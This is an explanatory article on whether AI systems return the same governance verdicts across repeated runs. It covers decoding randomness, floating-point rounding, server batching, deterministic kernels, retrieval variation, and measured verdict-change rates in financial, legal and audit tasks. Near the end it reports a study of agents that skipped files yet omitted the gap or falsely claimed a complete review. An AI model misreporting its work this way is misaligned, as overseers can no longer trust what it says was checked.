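# Reproducibility of AI governance judgements across repeated runs

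## What does it mean to reproduce an AI governance judgement?

A governance judgement is a decision by an AI system that applies a rule, policy or law to a case, or that recommends a policy. Reproducing it means giving the system the same case again and comparing the new result with the earlier one. Two runs can reach the same decision but differ in wording, in the facts behind the decision, or in both, so whether their results count as the same depends on what is compared. This matters because organisations often have to defend a decision long after the system returned it.

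The most familiar setting is credit, where the system reads an applicant's file and returns approve, refer (pass the file to a human) or deny. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, describes a bank whose system rejects a commercial loan. Six months later, the bank's federal examiner asks for the exact reason. A compliance audit checks conduct or documents against a rule. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, built a small task of this kind, in which the system investigates a synthetic transaction alert using a sanctions check, a customer profile and a risk score, then returns escalate, dismiss or investigate. A policy recommendation has no applicant and often no single rule to apply. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, had committees of five AI agents argue over a policy scenario for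 20 rounds and settle on one of three options.

Variation in such judgements is already a recognised risk. FINOS's *Non-Deterministic Behaviour*, an entry in a risk framework for financial institutions, lists varying risk assessments and unreliable compliance checks from identical inputs. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) warns that the same query can lead to different compliance determinations on different occasions. It concerns agents that check a planned action against layers of company rules before they proceed, correct the action or escalate to a human. Neither source reports how often the variation occurs. The measured rates come partly from governance tasks and partly from judge models, which are language models that grade outputs against criteria. Grading resembles a governance judgement in form, but it does not lead to someone being refused a loan, and a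 rate measured in one setting may not apply to the other.

### From tokens to verdicts

A language model is a program that produces text one token at a time. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model computes each token from its context, which includes the instructions, the applicant's file, any retrieved documents and the tokens it has already produced. It scores every token in a fixed vocabulary, and a decoding step turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token. That token joins the context, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

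Temperature controls how random the choice of token is. The decoder divides each token's score by the temperature, takes the exponential of the result, and divides that by the sum of these exponentials over all tokens so that the probabilities add up to one. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a customer-support example in which four candidate tokens, each standing for an action, have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

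| Action | Chance at temperature 0.5 | Chance at temperature 1 | Chance at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate case | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask for clarification | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny request | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

The scores are the same at every temperature. At temperature 1, the system would look up the order in about 64 attempts out of 100 and deny the request in about two. At temperature zero, the decoder takes the most probable token, which removes the deliberate random draw, but commercial services have other sources of variation.

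A run is one complete execution of the system on one case. It may involve one model call or dozens of calls mixed with database searches. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context and serving conditions, such as the hardware and the other requests in progress. Two branches of a bank can therefore use the same model through different instances. The verdict is the final decision a run returns, and the trace is the record of the steps, reasons and intermediate outputs that led to it.

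Hydari and Iqbal distinguish differences in wording from differences in action. Changing a few tokens can turn an order look-up into an escalation, while a whole paragraph can change without affecting the customer. Whether a judgement repeats therefore depends on which of these differences one counts.

### Four things that can repeat

The strictest test compares the exact text, character by character, and most systems fail it. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) found, on general test tasks, that a model rarely gave the same response ten times even under settings meant to remove randomness, but that the answer extracted from the response was often more stable. In a study of automated grading, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent 50 comparisons twice to hosted models that pick the better of two answers. Two of the models, Jev 1.14 and DReX-Max, made the same choice in all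 50 pairs but would have failed an audit that required identical outputs, because only 36% and 62% of their paired outputs, respectively, matched bit for bit. The probability attached to the choice had changed, by 0.014 on average for Jev and 0.007 for DReX-Max.

Outcome reproducibility requires only that repeated runs return the same verdict. This is usually what matters most to the applicant, because an approval has the same effect however it is worded.

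Process reproducibility concerns whether repeated runs rely on the same material facts, figures and steps. Suppose one run refuses a loan because debt repayments take up half the applicant's income, and another refuses it because of a missed payment three years ago. The verdicts match, but a lender that must tell the applicant why has two different explanations. How much difference is material depends on who is checking. Han notes that a trace that satisfies a bank examiner may not satisfy the rejected applicant. For systems that use tools, Khatchadourian offers a graded comparison of which tools appear in the trace, their order, their inputs and their results. Changing the order of two independent look-ups may be harmless, but running the same look-up on the wrong customer is not, and a list of tool names would not reveal that error.

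Historical reproducibility means that the system available today returns the verdict recorded in the past. Han measures it separately from agreement among present-day runs because a system can give the same verdict on every run now and still depart from the record. For example, a system that refused a case in March might approve it in ten out of ten runs this week because the provider has replaced the model in between.

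Passing one of these tests does not always mean passing the others. Runs that produce identical text will have identical verdicts, as long as the same software extracts the verdict from the text, but runs with identical verdicts may differ in their text and reasons. A matching record of steps does not guarantee a matching verdict either, since Khatchadourian found compliance cases in which the sequence of tool names repeated but the decision changed. Han responds by reporting a profile of several measures instead of one reproducibility score.

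### Ten runs on one loan application

Suppose a bank runs the same loan application through its system ten times with the same instructions, and the system approves it nine times and refuses it once. The modal verdict, the one returned most often, is approve. Modal agreement is the share of runs that return the modal verdict, here 9/10 or 0.90. Han averages this share over cases to measure outcome reproducibility. With only two possible verdicts, the more common one must account for at least half the runs, so modal agreement ranges from 0.50 to 1.

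The flip rate is the share of pairs of runs that disagree. Ten runs form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. The single refusal disagrees with each of the nine approvals, which makes 9 disagreeing pairs, and the other 36 pairs agree. The flip rate is therefore 9/45, or 0.20, meaning that two different runs picked at random have a one in five chance of disagreeing. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), a study of judge models, uses this definition. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), also about judge models, defines the flip rate as one minus the majority's share, which here gives 0.10. Both definitions are sound, but a 10% flip rate in one paper and a 20% rate in the other may describe identical behaviour.

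| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Modal agreement | 9 of 10 runs | 0.90 |
| Flip rate over pairs (Ayyagari; the sense used here) | 9 of 45 pairs | 0.20 |
| Flip rate as minority share (Yagubyan) | 1 − 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Case unanimity (Khatchadourian) | 1 if all runs agree, otherwise 0 | 0 |

Case unanimity is the strictest of these, and it also depends on the number of runs. Khatchadourian calculates that if each run independently has a 0.9 chance of one verdict and a 0.1 chance of another, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, while eight runs of the same system will all agree only about 43% of the time.

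An average over many cases can hide an unstable one. Suppose this application is one of 50 and the other 49 never vary. The mean flip rate is then 0.004, which looks negligible and is no use to the applicant. Ayyagari splits the average into the share of cases that ever change (here 2%) and the mean flip rate among those cases (here 0.20), which multiply to give 0.004.

It also matters which verdicts a system alternates between. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used a judge model to assess 774 records of agents' work eight times each. Mean modal agreement was 0.977, and all eight assessments matched for 705 of the records. Of the remaining 69, 43 involved disagreement over whether the agent had claimed its review was complete or had only failed to disclose a gap. A flip rate does not show this pattern because it counts every change of verdict equally. In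 a credit system, switching between approve and refer causes delay, but switching between approve and deny may mean that someone loses a house. Reports should therefore include the raw counts of each verdict alongside the rate.

### Why bounded variance needs a tolerance

Developers may describe a system's outputs as having "bounded variance", which is true of every system that gives yes/no verdicts. If an approval is scored as 1 and a refusal as 0, and p is the probability of approval, the variance is p(1 − p). This is 0.09 at p = 0.9 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5, so a bank that decided each application by tossing a fair coin would also have bounded variance. Similarly, a risk score confined to the range from 0 to 100 can never have a variance above 2,500.

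The phrase becomes informative once someone names a tolerance in advance. Bounded variance here means variation across runs that stays below such a limit. A bank might require a flip rate of at most 0.05 on every application. The ten-run example fails that test and would pass a limit of 0.25, which is why the limit has to come before the results. The flip rate and the variance are also two views of one quantity, since two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), exactly twice the variance. A limit of 0.05 therefore demands that the system return its usual verdict at least 97.4% of the time. (For p = 0.9 the formula gives 0.18 and not 0.20, because it allows a run to pair with itself. The count of 45 pairs does not.)

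### Deterministic recursion and hidden path-dependence

Many systems draft an assessment, then revise it repeatedly by feeding each draft back in. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, writes such a loop as a(t+1) = F(a(t)), where a(t) is the text after t rounds and F is the operation that turns each text into the next. These loops may include random token choices. If each text completely determines the next, the loop is a deterministic recursion.

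A process with no randomness can still depend on something other than the facts. Suppose a review procedure starts from a provisional risk score and, in each round, moves the score 20% further from 50. After 20 rounds, a file that starts at 51 reaches about 88, while one that starts at 49 falls to about 12. Repeating the procedure from the same starting score always gives exactly the same final score. But if the provisional score depended on something trivial, such as the order of two paragraphs, the verdict depends on it too.

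A judgement is path-dependent when it depends on the route or the starting point as well as the facts of the case. Exact reruns can't reveal this, even when they all agree, so a test has to vary the starting point while keeping the facts fixed. Shimao and colleagues reworded a policy scenario without changing its meaning, and the recommendation often changed even though exact reruns of their self-hosted committees gave identical results.

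Neither phrase has a settled definition in this literature. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) uses "path dependence" for a difference in success when a model receives the same information in a different order. *Well Begun, Half Done* (2025) uses it to mean that the opening tokens of an answer constrain the reasoning that follows. Shimao and colleagues refer to sensitivity to nearby initial conditions. The broad sense given above covers all of these, but each finding needs a description of what the experimenters varied.

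### Reproducibility, correctness and fairness

A system can give the same wrong result every time. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but inaccurate. Similarly, a credit system that treats monthly income as annual income could refuse the same sound applicant ten times out of ten. The chapter adds that a thermometer with random fluctuations cannot be accurate in any useful sense. For verdicts, the limit on accuracy depends on how much the runs disagree. In the loan example, the runs were right nine times in ten if approval is the correct answer, and once in ten if refusal is. When only one verdict is correct, modal agreement is the highest share of the observed runs that could have been right about that case, but it does not guarantee any minimum.

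A system can also give consistent verdicts by ignoring the details of each case. One that refuses every application has a modal agreement of 1 and a flip rate of 0. To detect this, Han measures verdict differentiation, which is how much a system's verdicts vary between cases. The measure uses the most common verdict for each case. It is 0 when all cases of one type get the same verdict and 1 when they divide evenly among the permitted verdicts. A high value isn't necessarily better, since a system should refuse every application in a batch if they are all hopeless.

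Repeated runs on one person's file can't show whether a system is fair, because fairness requires a comparison between people. A system could refuse every applicant from a particular neighbourhood, for the same stated reasons each time, and still pass any test of repetition. Han separates fairness from reproducibility, noting that an unbiased decision may leave too little evidence for anyone to reconstruct it, and that a fully documented one may still be biased. But if the verdict varies between runs, two applicants with identical files can get different answers, and the one refused by chance has a grievance even if the bank treats every group equally on average.

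## Why can the same model answer the same input differently?

When a bank sends a model the same loan application twice, only the input is sure to be the same. The answer also depends on how the decoder draws tokens, how the hardware rounds numbers and what other work the server is doing at the time. Setting the temperature to zero removes only the first of these sources of variation. Researchers have measured the others mostly on mathematics problems, quiz questions and short texts, so their studies show how variation arises but not how often a loan decision changes.

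### Random sampling

Above temperature zero, the decoder picks each token using a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. It lays the token probabilities end to end along that interval and takes the token whose range contains the number. In the customer-support example at temperature 1, looking up the order covers the range from 0 to 0.637, escalating covers 0.637 to 0.839, asking for clarification covers 0.839 to 0.981, and denying the request covers 0.981 to 1. A draw of 0.40 leads to a look-up and a draw of 0.99 to a denial.

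The random number generator is an ordinary program that produces the same sequence of draws whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal therefore argue that sampling does not make a model unrepeatable in principle. Two copies with the same weights, context, decoding code and seed will produce the same text, as long as both compute the same probabilities at every step.

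That condition often fails on shared servers. Suppose the look-up has a probability of 0.637 and the draw is 0.636, which selects the look-up. If a tiny numerical difference lowers that probability to 0.635, the same seed and draw select escalation. Some providers offer a seed setting but promise only best-effort repeatability. Setting the temperature to zero avoids the draw, but the numerical difference remains.

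### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent for the size. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates (0.1 + 1000) − 1000. The sum in brackets is 1000.1, which needs five digits, so the computer stores 1000 and the answer is 0. If it calculates 0.1 + (1000 − 1000) instead, the bracket is exactly 0 and the answer is 0.1. The order of addition changes the result, which cannot happen in exact arithmetic. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

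Each token's score depends on many such sums, and models usually run in formats with few digits. FP32, a 32-bit format, keeps 23 binary digits after the leading one. The 16-bit formats FP16 and BF16 keep 10 and 7. Near 1, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.008 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the sum rounds back to 1, and it does so again when 0.0027 is added, so the total is 1. FP32 gives the same total in both orders.

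Such a difference changes the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues recorded one case in BF16 at temperature zero. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%. The decoder chose the more probable token each time, so it wrote "know" in one run and "have" in the other, and each run then continued from a different text. In a loan assessment, the near-tie might be between "stable" and "irregular" as the next word about an applicant's income, and the rest of the assessment would build on whichever word was chosen.

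Outputs generated from the same input can diverge quickly. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran three models at temperature zero and changed only how many inputs the hardware processed together. In BF16, the first generated token differed in 2.1% of cases, and by the twentieth token the figure was 25%. In FP16 the figures were 0.4% and 3.6%, and in FP32 no case diverged. Khatri also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise spam and the sentiment of film reviews. A probe's verdict changed in 12.9% of cases when the generated tokens had diverged, but in at most 0.15% when they matched, so rounding affected the classification mostly through the different text it produced.

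In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) examined the probabilities that models assign to candidate tokens. They ran four models on four kinds of chip, 50 times per configuration, with each test question sharing the chip with 1, 3, 7 or 15 others. Most probabilities barely changed, largely because most candidate tokens have almost no chance of being selected. The changes were concentrated in tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, and were similar across models and chips.

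The conversion from scores to probabilities explains this pattern. With only two candidate tokens, the probability of one of them is p = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is its score minus the other's. A small change in d changes p by about p(1 − p) times that amount. Raising d by 0.1 moves a probability of 0.50 to 0.525, but 0.99 only to 0.991. Small score changes are therefore unlikely to alter an answer in which the model is nearly certain at every step, while a long answer with many open choices can diverge at many points. Fu and colleagues suggest that the probabilities from one run might be used to estimate how easily an answer would change, without repeating it, but they did not test this.

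### How much numerical precision matters

Yuan and colleagues measured the combined effect on finished answers. They tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two of them reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Each model attempted the same five sets of mathematics and programming problems at temperature zero in 12 configurations: two types of chip, either two or four chips, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 problems at a time. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems.

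| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 points | 5.74 points | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 points | 6.00 points | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 points | 1.30 points | 0 |

The largest figures are partly due to the small size of the test, where one answer out of 30 moves the score by 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the first model's standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.04 points. Although its average score was fairly steady, more than 90% of its answers in BF16 differed somewhere in their text between configurations, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

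FP32 greatly reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Khatri found no divergence in FP32 but followed each text for only 20 tokens, whereas Yuan and colleagues let the reasoning models write up to 32,768. FP32 also roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. To save memory, Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts each one to 32 bits just before using it. LayerCast needed 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

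Numerical precision also affects results above temperature zero, though less consistently. When Yuan and colleagues averaged accuracy over repeated runs at temperature 0.7, the average usually varied more between configurations in BF16 than in FP32. The first model in the table was an exception on AIME'24, where its average over 64 runs per problem varied by 0.74 points in FP32 and 0.37 in BF16. They attribute this exception to the small number of problems.

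### Other requests on the same server

The same chip can add numbers in different orders for the same request, which is harder to explain than a difference between chips. Some operations on a graphics processor run thousands of calculations in parallel and add up the results in whatever order they finish, but a language model does not normally use these operations when it generates text. Yuan and colleagues give the common explanation that this finishing order causes the variation, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes their passage to dispute it. The lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same answer every time.

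The lab traces most of the variation to batching. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and processes them together. The low-level routines that do the arithmetic, called kernels, adapt to the size of the batch. When the batch is large, each processor core can add up all the numbers for one request by itself. When it is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits one request's sum among several cores and combines the partial sums at the end. This changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding. The server is deterministic in that identical batches give identical results, but a bank using a shared service cannot see or choose the other customers' requests.

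A kernel is batch-invariant if its result for a request does not depend on the batch size. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) tested whether batching caused the differences they saw. They ran each text twice alone and then in a batch. The two runs alone never differed. In a batch of 32, a small Qwen model in FP16 changed its top token at 62 of 32,640 steps. All 62 changes occurred in the 4.3% of steps where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart.

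Their results also show that a test can easily miss the problem. In BF16, with texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the leading scores at about 54% of steps, while a batch of 32 never changed it. With texts of 512 tokens, no batch size they tried had any effect. A supplier who tested only at that length could report perfect repeatability and then lose it on a shorter document.

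Three studies measured variation differently and found no consistent benefit from smaller batches. Fu and colleagues found more variation across repeated runs with larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more variation across hardware configurations with smaller ones. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the typical difference between running an input alone and running it in a batch changed by only 3% between batches of 2 and 64.

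### Batch-invariant kernels

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab used its batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

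The kernels fix the order of addition in the three operations that need it. For normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the model, each request's sum can stay on one core even if other cores are idle. For matrix multiplication, the lab used one kernel configuration for every batch size, which was about 20% slower than the standard library. Attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens, is harder because a long document makes the sum too slow for a single core. A standard kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250, with the number of pieces depending on how busy the processor is. The lab's kernel instead fixes the piece size at 256, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232, and the additions happen in the same order whatever else the server is doing.

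Deterministic software runs more slowly. On one graphics processor running an 8-billion-parameter model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the usual software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved attention kernel cut that to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than with the usual software.

SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, adopted the kernels the same month. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%, though on a different workload from the lab's. In 50 trials with varying batches, the ordinary mode gave as many as 18 different outputs for one prompt, while the deterministic mode always gave one. SGLang's developers also added a sampling method that ties each draw to a seed, so runs above temperature zero can be repeated too. SGLang's later documentation, *Deterministic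 Inference*, describes support for more kinds of hardware.

vLLM, another widely used serving program, offers the feature in beta. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists support for chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, where an earlier vLLM version required recent NVIDIA models, and there is a separate version for vLLM on Huawei's Ascend chips. Outside testing is thin. Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tried the initial vLLM code and found that the outputs of every small model they tested still depended on the batch. They had not tested the model for which the developers claimed success, so their result shows only that the first version did not work everywhere.

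In both programs an operator has to switch the feature on. A bank that runs its own model can do that and accept the slower service, but a customer of a hosted service depends on the provider to do so. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different chip or software version may still give a different result with the feature on, so two instances of one model can disagree even if each always repeats its own answers.

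### Training for wider token margins

Since rounding matters only near a tie, another approach is to train the model so that near-ties become rarer. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty added a penalty to the usual training objective:

L = L_CE + λ · max(0, m − g)

Here L_CE is the ordinary loss, which rewards predicting the right token, g is the gap between the two highest scores, and m is the desired margin. λ sets the weight of the penalty and was 1 in their main experiments. With a margin of 1.5, a gap of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 1, and a gap of 2 incurs none. They set m to twice the size that 99.9% of measured disturbances did not exceed, because the leading score could fall by that amount while the runner-up rises by the same amount.

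They tested this on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained on school mathematics problems, and compared it with ordinary training on the same problems. The share of answers that differed between running alone and running in a batch of 32 fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 35.94% to 33.06%. The changes that remained were no harder to trigger than before, with a median gap of 0.125 between the leading scores in both versions. The worst case did not improve because the penalty discourages small gaps without forbidding them, and training does not change the hardware's rounding.

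The benefit did not carry over to other material either. After training on mathematics, the model's answers to programming tasks diverged slightly more often than before. Every model in the training experiments had about 0.5 billion parameters or fewer, and some gained nothing at the recommended margin. The method makes divergence less frequent on familiar material, which is of limited use to an organisation that needs a particular decision to repeat. A different approach leaves the model unchanged and uses a slower deterministic method to recompute only the steps with a small gap. On the models that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty examined, this meant recomputing 8% to 18.6% of steps.

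### Routing inside mixture-of-experts models

Many large models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. Hydari and Iqbal point out that this routing need not be random. The same input, weights, batch and software can give the same route every time.

A token's route through the experts can still depend on the batch. The router scores the experts, and rounding can reverse the order of two nearly tied scores, just as it can with token scores. The token then passes through different weights, which can change later calculations by far more than the original rounding error. Some implementations also cap the number of tokens that one expert can process from a batch, so another customer's tokens can fill that expert's capacity. Hydari and Iqbal list such load effects among the practical sources of variation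 but do not measure them.

The Feynman experiment gives some indirect evidence of how much routing matters. Its model is a mixture of experts, and it produced 1,000 identical texts once the batch-invariant kernels were in place. In that set-up, at least, routing added no variation that remained after the order of addition was fixed. LMSYS's first release did not support mixture-of-experts models, but SGLang's documentation later included an example configuration for one, and vLLM's list of tested models contains several.

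### Inputs that only look the same

Sometimes the model receives a different input even though the user submits the same request. A loan officer may submit the same file twice while the system adds today's date, a fresh reply from a credit bureau or a revised lending policy. Hydari and Iqbal distinguish the visible request from the context the system assembles, which can also include memory of earlier conversations and the list of available tools. If any of that changes, controlling the seed or kernel cannot make the runs match. A model update also changes the conditions, even if the context is identical.

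Document retrieval is a common source of such unnoticed changes. Many systems search a collection of policies or records and insert the best matches into the model's context. In *ContextNest*, Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeating a search returns the same documents. They generated 1,060 documents in the style of a company's internal manuals and standards, wrote 50 queries, and ran each query 20 times with three search methods. One method, dense vector search, converts texts into lists of numbers and looks for documents whose numbers are close to the query's. It returned three documents per query and used HNSW, an index that saves time by finding approximate neighbours without comparing the query with every document.

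Sulpovar and colleagues measured overlap as the number of documents two result sets share, divided by the number of different documents across both sets. Two sets of three that share two documents contain four different documents, so their overlap is 0.5. The dense search had a mean overlap of 0.611, or about two shared documents out of three. Its results varied on 40 of the 50 queries, and the mean overlap on the worst query was 0.210. Keyword search and ContextNest's own method, which selects documents by their labels, both scored 1.000.

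The test's design made variation likely, because Sulpovar and colleagues rebuilt the index after every five repetitions with the documents in a new random order and set the search to explore only a small part of it. They regard both as realistic for working systems, but the result does not show that an unchanged index would return different documents from one minute to the next. The first author's company develops ContextNest, although ordinary keyword search was just as stable. The test examined only which documents the search returned, so it does not show how often a different set would have changed the model's answer.

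Stable retrieval can still supply the wrong document. In a separate test, Sulpovar and colleagues left archived versions of some documents in the collection alongside the current ones. When asked which error format the company's software interfaces use, a model using keyword search confidently answered from a superseded standard. An organisation can catch such errors if it stores the retrieved passages and their version numbers with each trace. It can also feed the same passages back to the model to find out whether a changed verdict came from the search or from the model.

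## How often does the verdict change when nothing else does?

Published rates range from no change in 320 runs to at least one change on half of all questions. The concern goes back at least to 2024, when *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* ran five models repeatedly on eight general tasks and found that accuracy could vary by up to 15% between supposedly identical runs. Later studies counted how often the decision itself changed. Some used financial, legal and audit questions, which resemble governance judgements. Others used judge models that pick the better of two answers.

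### Financial decisions

Han wrote 32 fictional cases, eight each on credit, trading, money-laundering alerts and portfolio rebalancing (restoring a portfolio to its intended mix of assets). Each group has a short list of permitted verdicts, such as approve, refer or deny for credit. Han ran the cases on a local machine using Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters. Han ran each case five times at each of three settings, keeping the case files and instructions fixed.

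| Temperature | Seed | Mean modal agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Varied | 1.000 |
| Model's default | Varied | 0.912 |
| Model's default | Not set | 0.831 |

At temperature zero, where the seed has no effect, every case got the same verdict in all five runs. At the default temperature, agreement fell to 0.912 or 0.831. Choosing between two verdicts by coin toss would average about 0.69 over five runs. In the 0.912 condition, 13 of the 32 cases received more than one verdict, nearly always because one run of the five differed, and the flip rate over pairs of runs was 17%. The difference between 0.912 and 0.831 may be partly chance, since the decoder sampled at random in both conditions, and a separate set of ten runs per case at the default temperature gave 0.903.

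Han then compared the local model with two Anthropic models on shared servers, using the tightest controls each service allows. The local model, at temperature zero, returned the modal verdict in all 320 runs (ten per case). Claude Haiku 4.5, also at temperature zero, did so in 319 of 320. Claude Opus 5 does not accept a temperature setting, so it ran at the provider's default and did so in 959 of 960. In the one Opus exception, a clear credit approval became a referral, which the model justified by citing a single delinquency in the applicant's record.

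Han presents the two exceptions as counterexamples to the idea that a hosted model always gives the same verdict, and declines to estimate a rate from them. The local model's perfect score also calls for caution, because a system that departed from its usual verdict once in every 100 runs on average would still have about a 4% chance of showing no change in 320 runs. The test also doesn't show that hosting caused the exceptions, because the local and hosted models were different models.

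The Opus result also suggests that random token choices need not produce random verdicts. A model that strongly favours approval can word its answer in many ways and still approve. The small local model, also at its default setting, changed its verdict far more often. The two defaults may differ, which limits the comparison, but it is still a reason not to predict a system's stability from its temperature alone.

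### Contested legal questions

Legal disputes are a harder test because competent people disagree about the answer. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) built 500 questions from US federal appeal court decisions in which one judge dissented. They had a language model condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed and no hint of the outcome. They asked three models which party should win, 20 times per question at temperature zero. They let each model reason at length, then asked it in a follow-up request to name one party.

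They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers included both parties. This test is strict because a single dissenting answer fails it. It doesn't give a flip rate, but it does limit what the rate can be. With one dissent, 19 of the 190 pairs of answers disagree (10%), while a ten-to-ten split gives 100 disagreeing pairs (53%). The last column of the table applies those two extremes to every unstable question.

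| Model | Unstable questions | Possible flip rate over pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 of 500 (10.6%) | 1.1% to 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 (43.0%) | 4.3% to 22.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 of 500 (50.4%) | 5.0% to 26.5% |

The true figure for GPT-4o and Gemini is probably nearer the lower end, because a disproportionate number of their unstable questions had nearly unanimous answers. But a litigant whose case was among the evenly split ones would have had a nearly even chance of either verdict.

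The three models were mostly unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on only 24 questions, more than the 11 or 12 expected if their instabilities were unrelated, and the correlations between models ranged from 0.12 to 0.18. A case can therefore be borderline for one model and clear for another, so an organisation can't reliably identify the risky cases by judging which ones look hard. Question length didn't predict instability for GPT-4o or Claude either, although Gemini was somewhat less stable on longer questions.

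Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tested OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model with its temperature fixed at 1, on 50 of the questions. It was unstable on 14 of them (28%), so it was probably more stable than GPT-4o at temperature zero. A legal expert who read pairs of opposing answers found no unsound analysis in them. The answers differed in the weight given to the same arguments. All of these models are now about two years old or more, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

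National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) summarises a larger experiment by its author, who ran 12,000 tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Each task was run 1,000 times under settings chosen to make the output as consistent as possible. The tasks were multiple-choice questions of legal knowledge, analysis of new facts, and research that required citing authorities. Each kind had a complex version and a simpler one with fewer, shorter parts. The ranges in the table cover the four models.

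| Task | Consistency, complex version | Consistency, simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Analysis | 17–61% | 62–92% |
| Research | Below 26% | 21–75% |

These percentages measure agreement in both reasoning and outcome, so two runs that reached the same conclusion by different arguments counted as inconsistent. The closest figure to a verdict-only rate is for Opus 4, the best performer on the simpler tasks, which reached a conflicting conclusion about once in 15 attempts. At 1,000 tests per task, the 12,000 tests covered a dozen tasks at most, so the results are precise for those tasks but weaker evidence about legal work in general. The most useful result is that the same models that almost never varied on multiple-choice questions varied a great deal when they had to apply the law to facts.

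### Checking reports and documents

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* offers a test closer to an internal audit. It covers 774 runs in which software agents were asked to review a set of files but did not open them all. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, received each agent's report and a list of the files the agent had and had not opened. It classified the report as admitting the gap, leaving it out, or falsely claiming a complete review. Like a compliance system, the judge model was applying a written criterion to a record.

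The judge gave the same verdict in all eight runs on identical input for 705 of the 774 records (91.1%). In the other 69, about two of the eight verdicts differed from the majority on average. The single verdict originally published for each record matched the majority of the eight in 97.3% of cases. The judge varied on 8.9% of the records, a much smaller share than GPT-4o or Gemini on the legal questions and close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 10.6%. However, the judge had only eight runs in which to vary, compared with 20 for those models. Its task was also easier in one respect, since it received the decisive facts and only had to compare them with what the report claimed.

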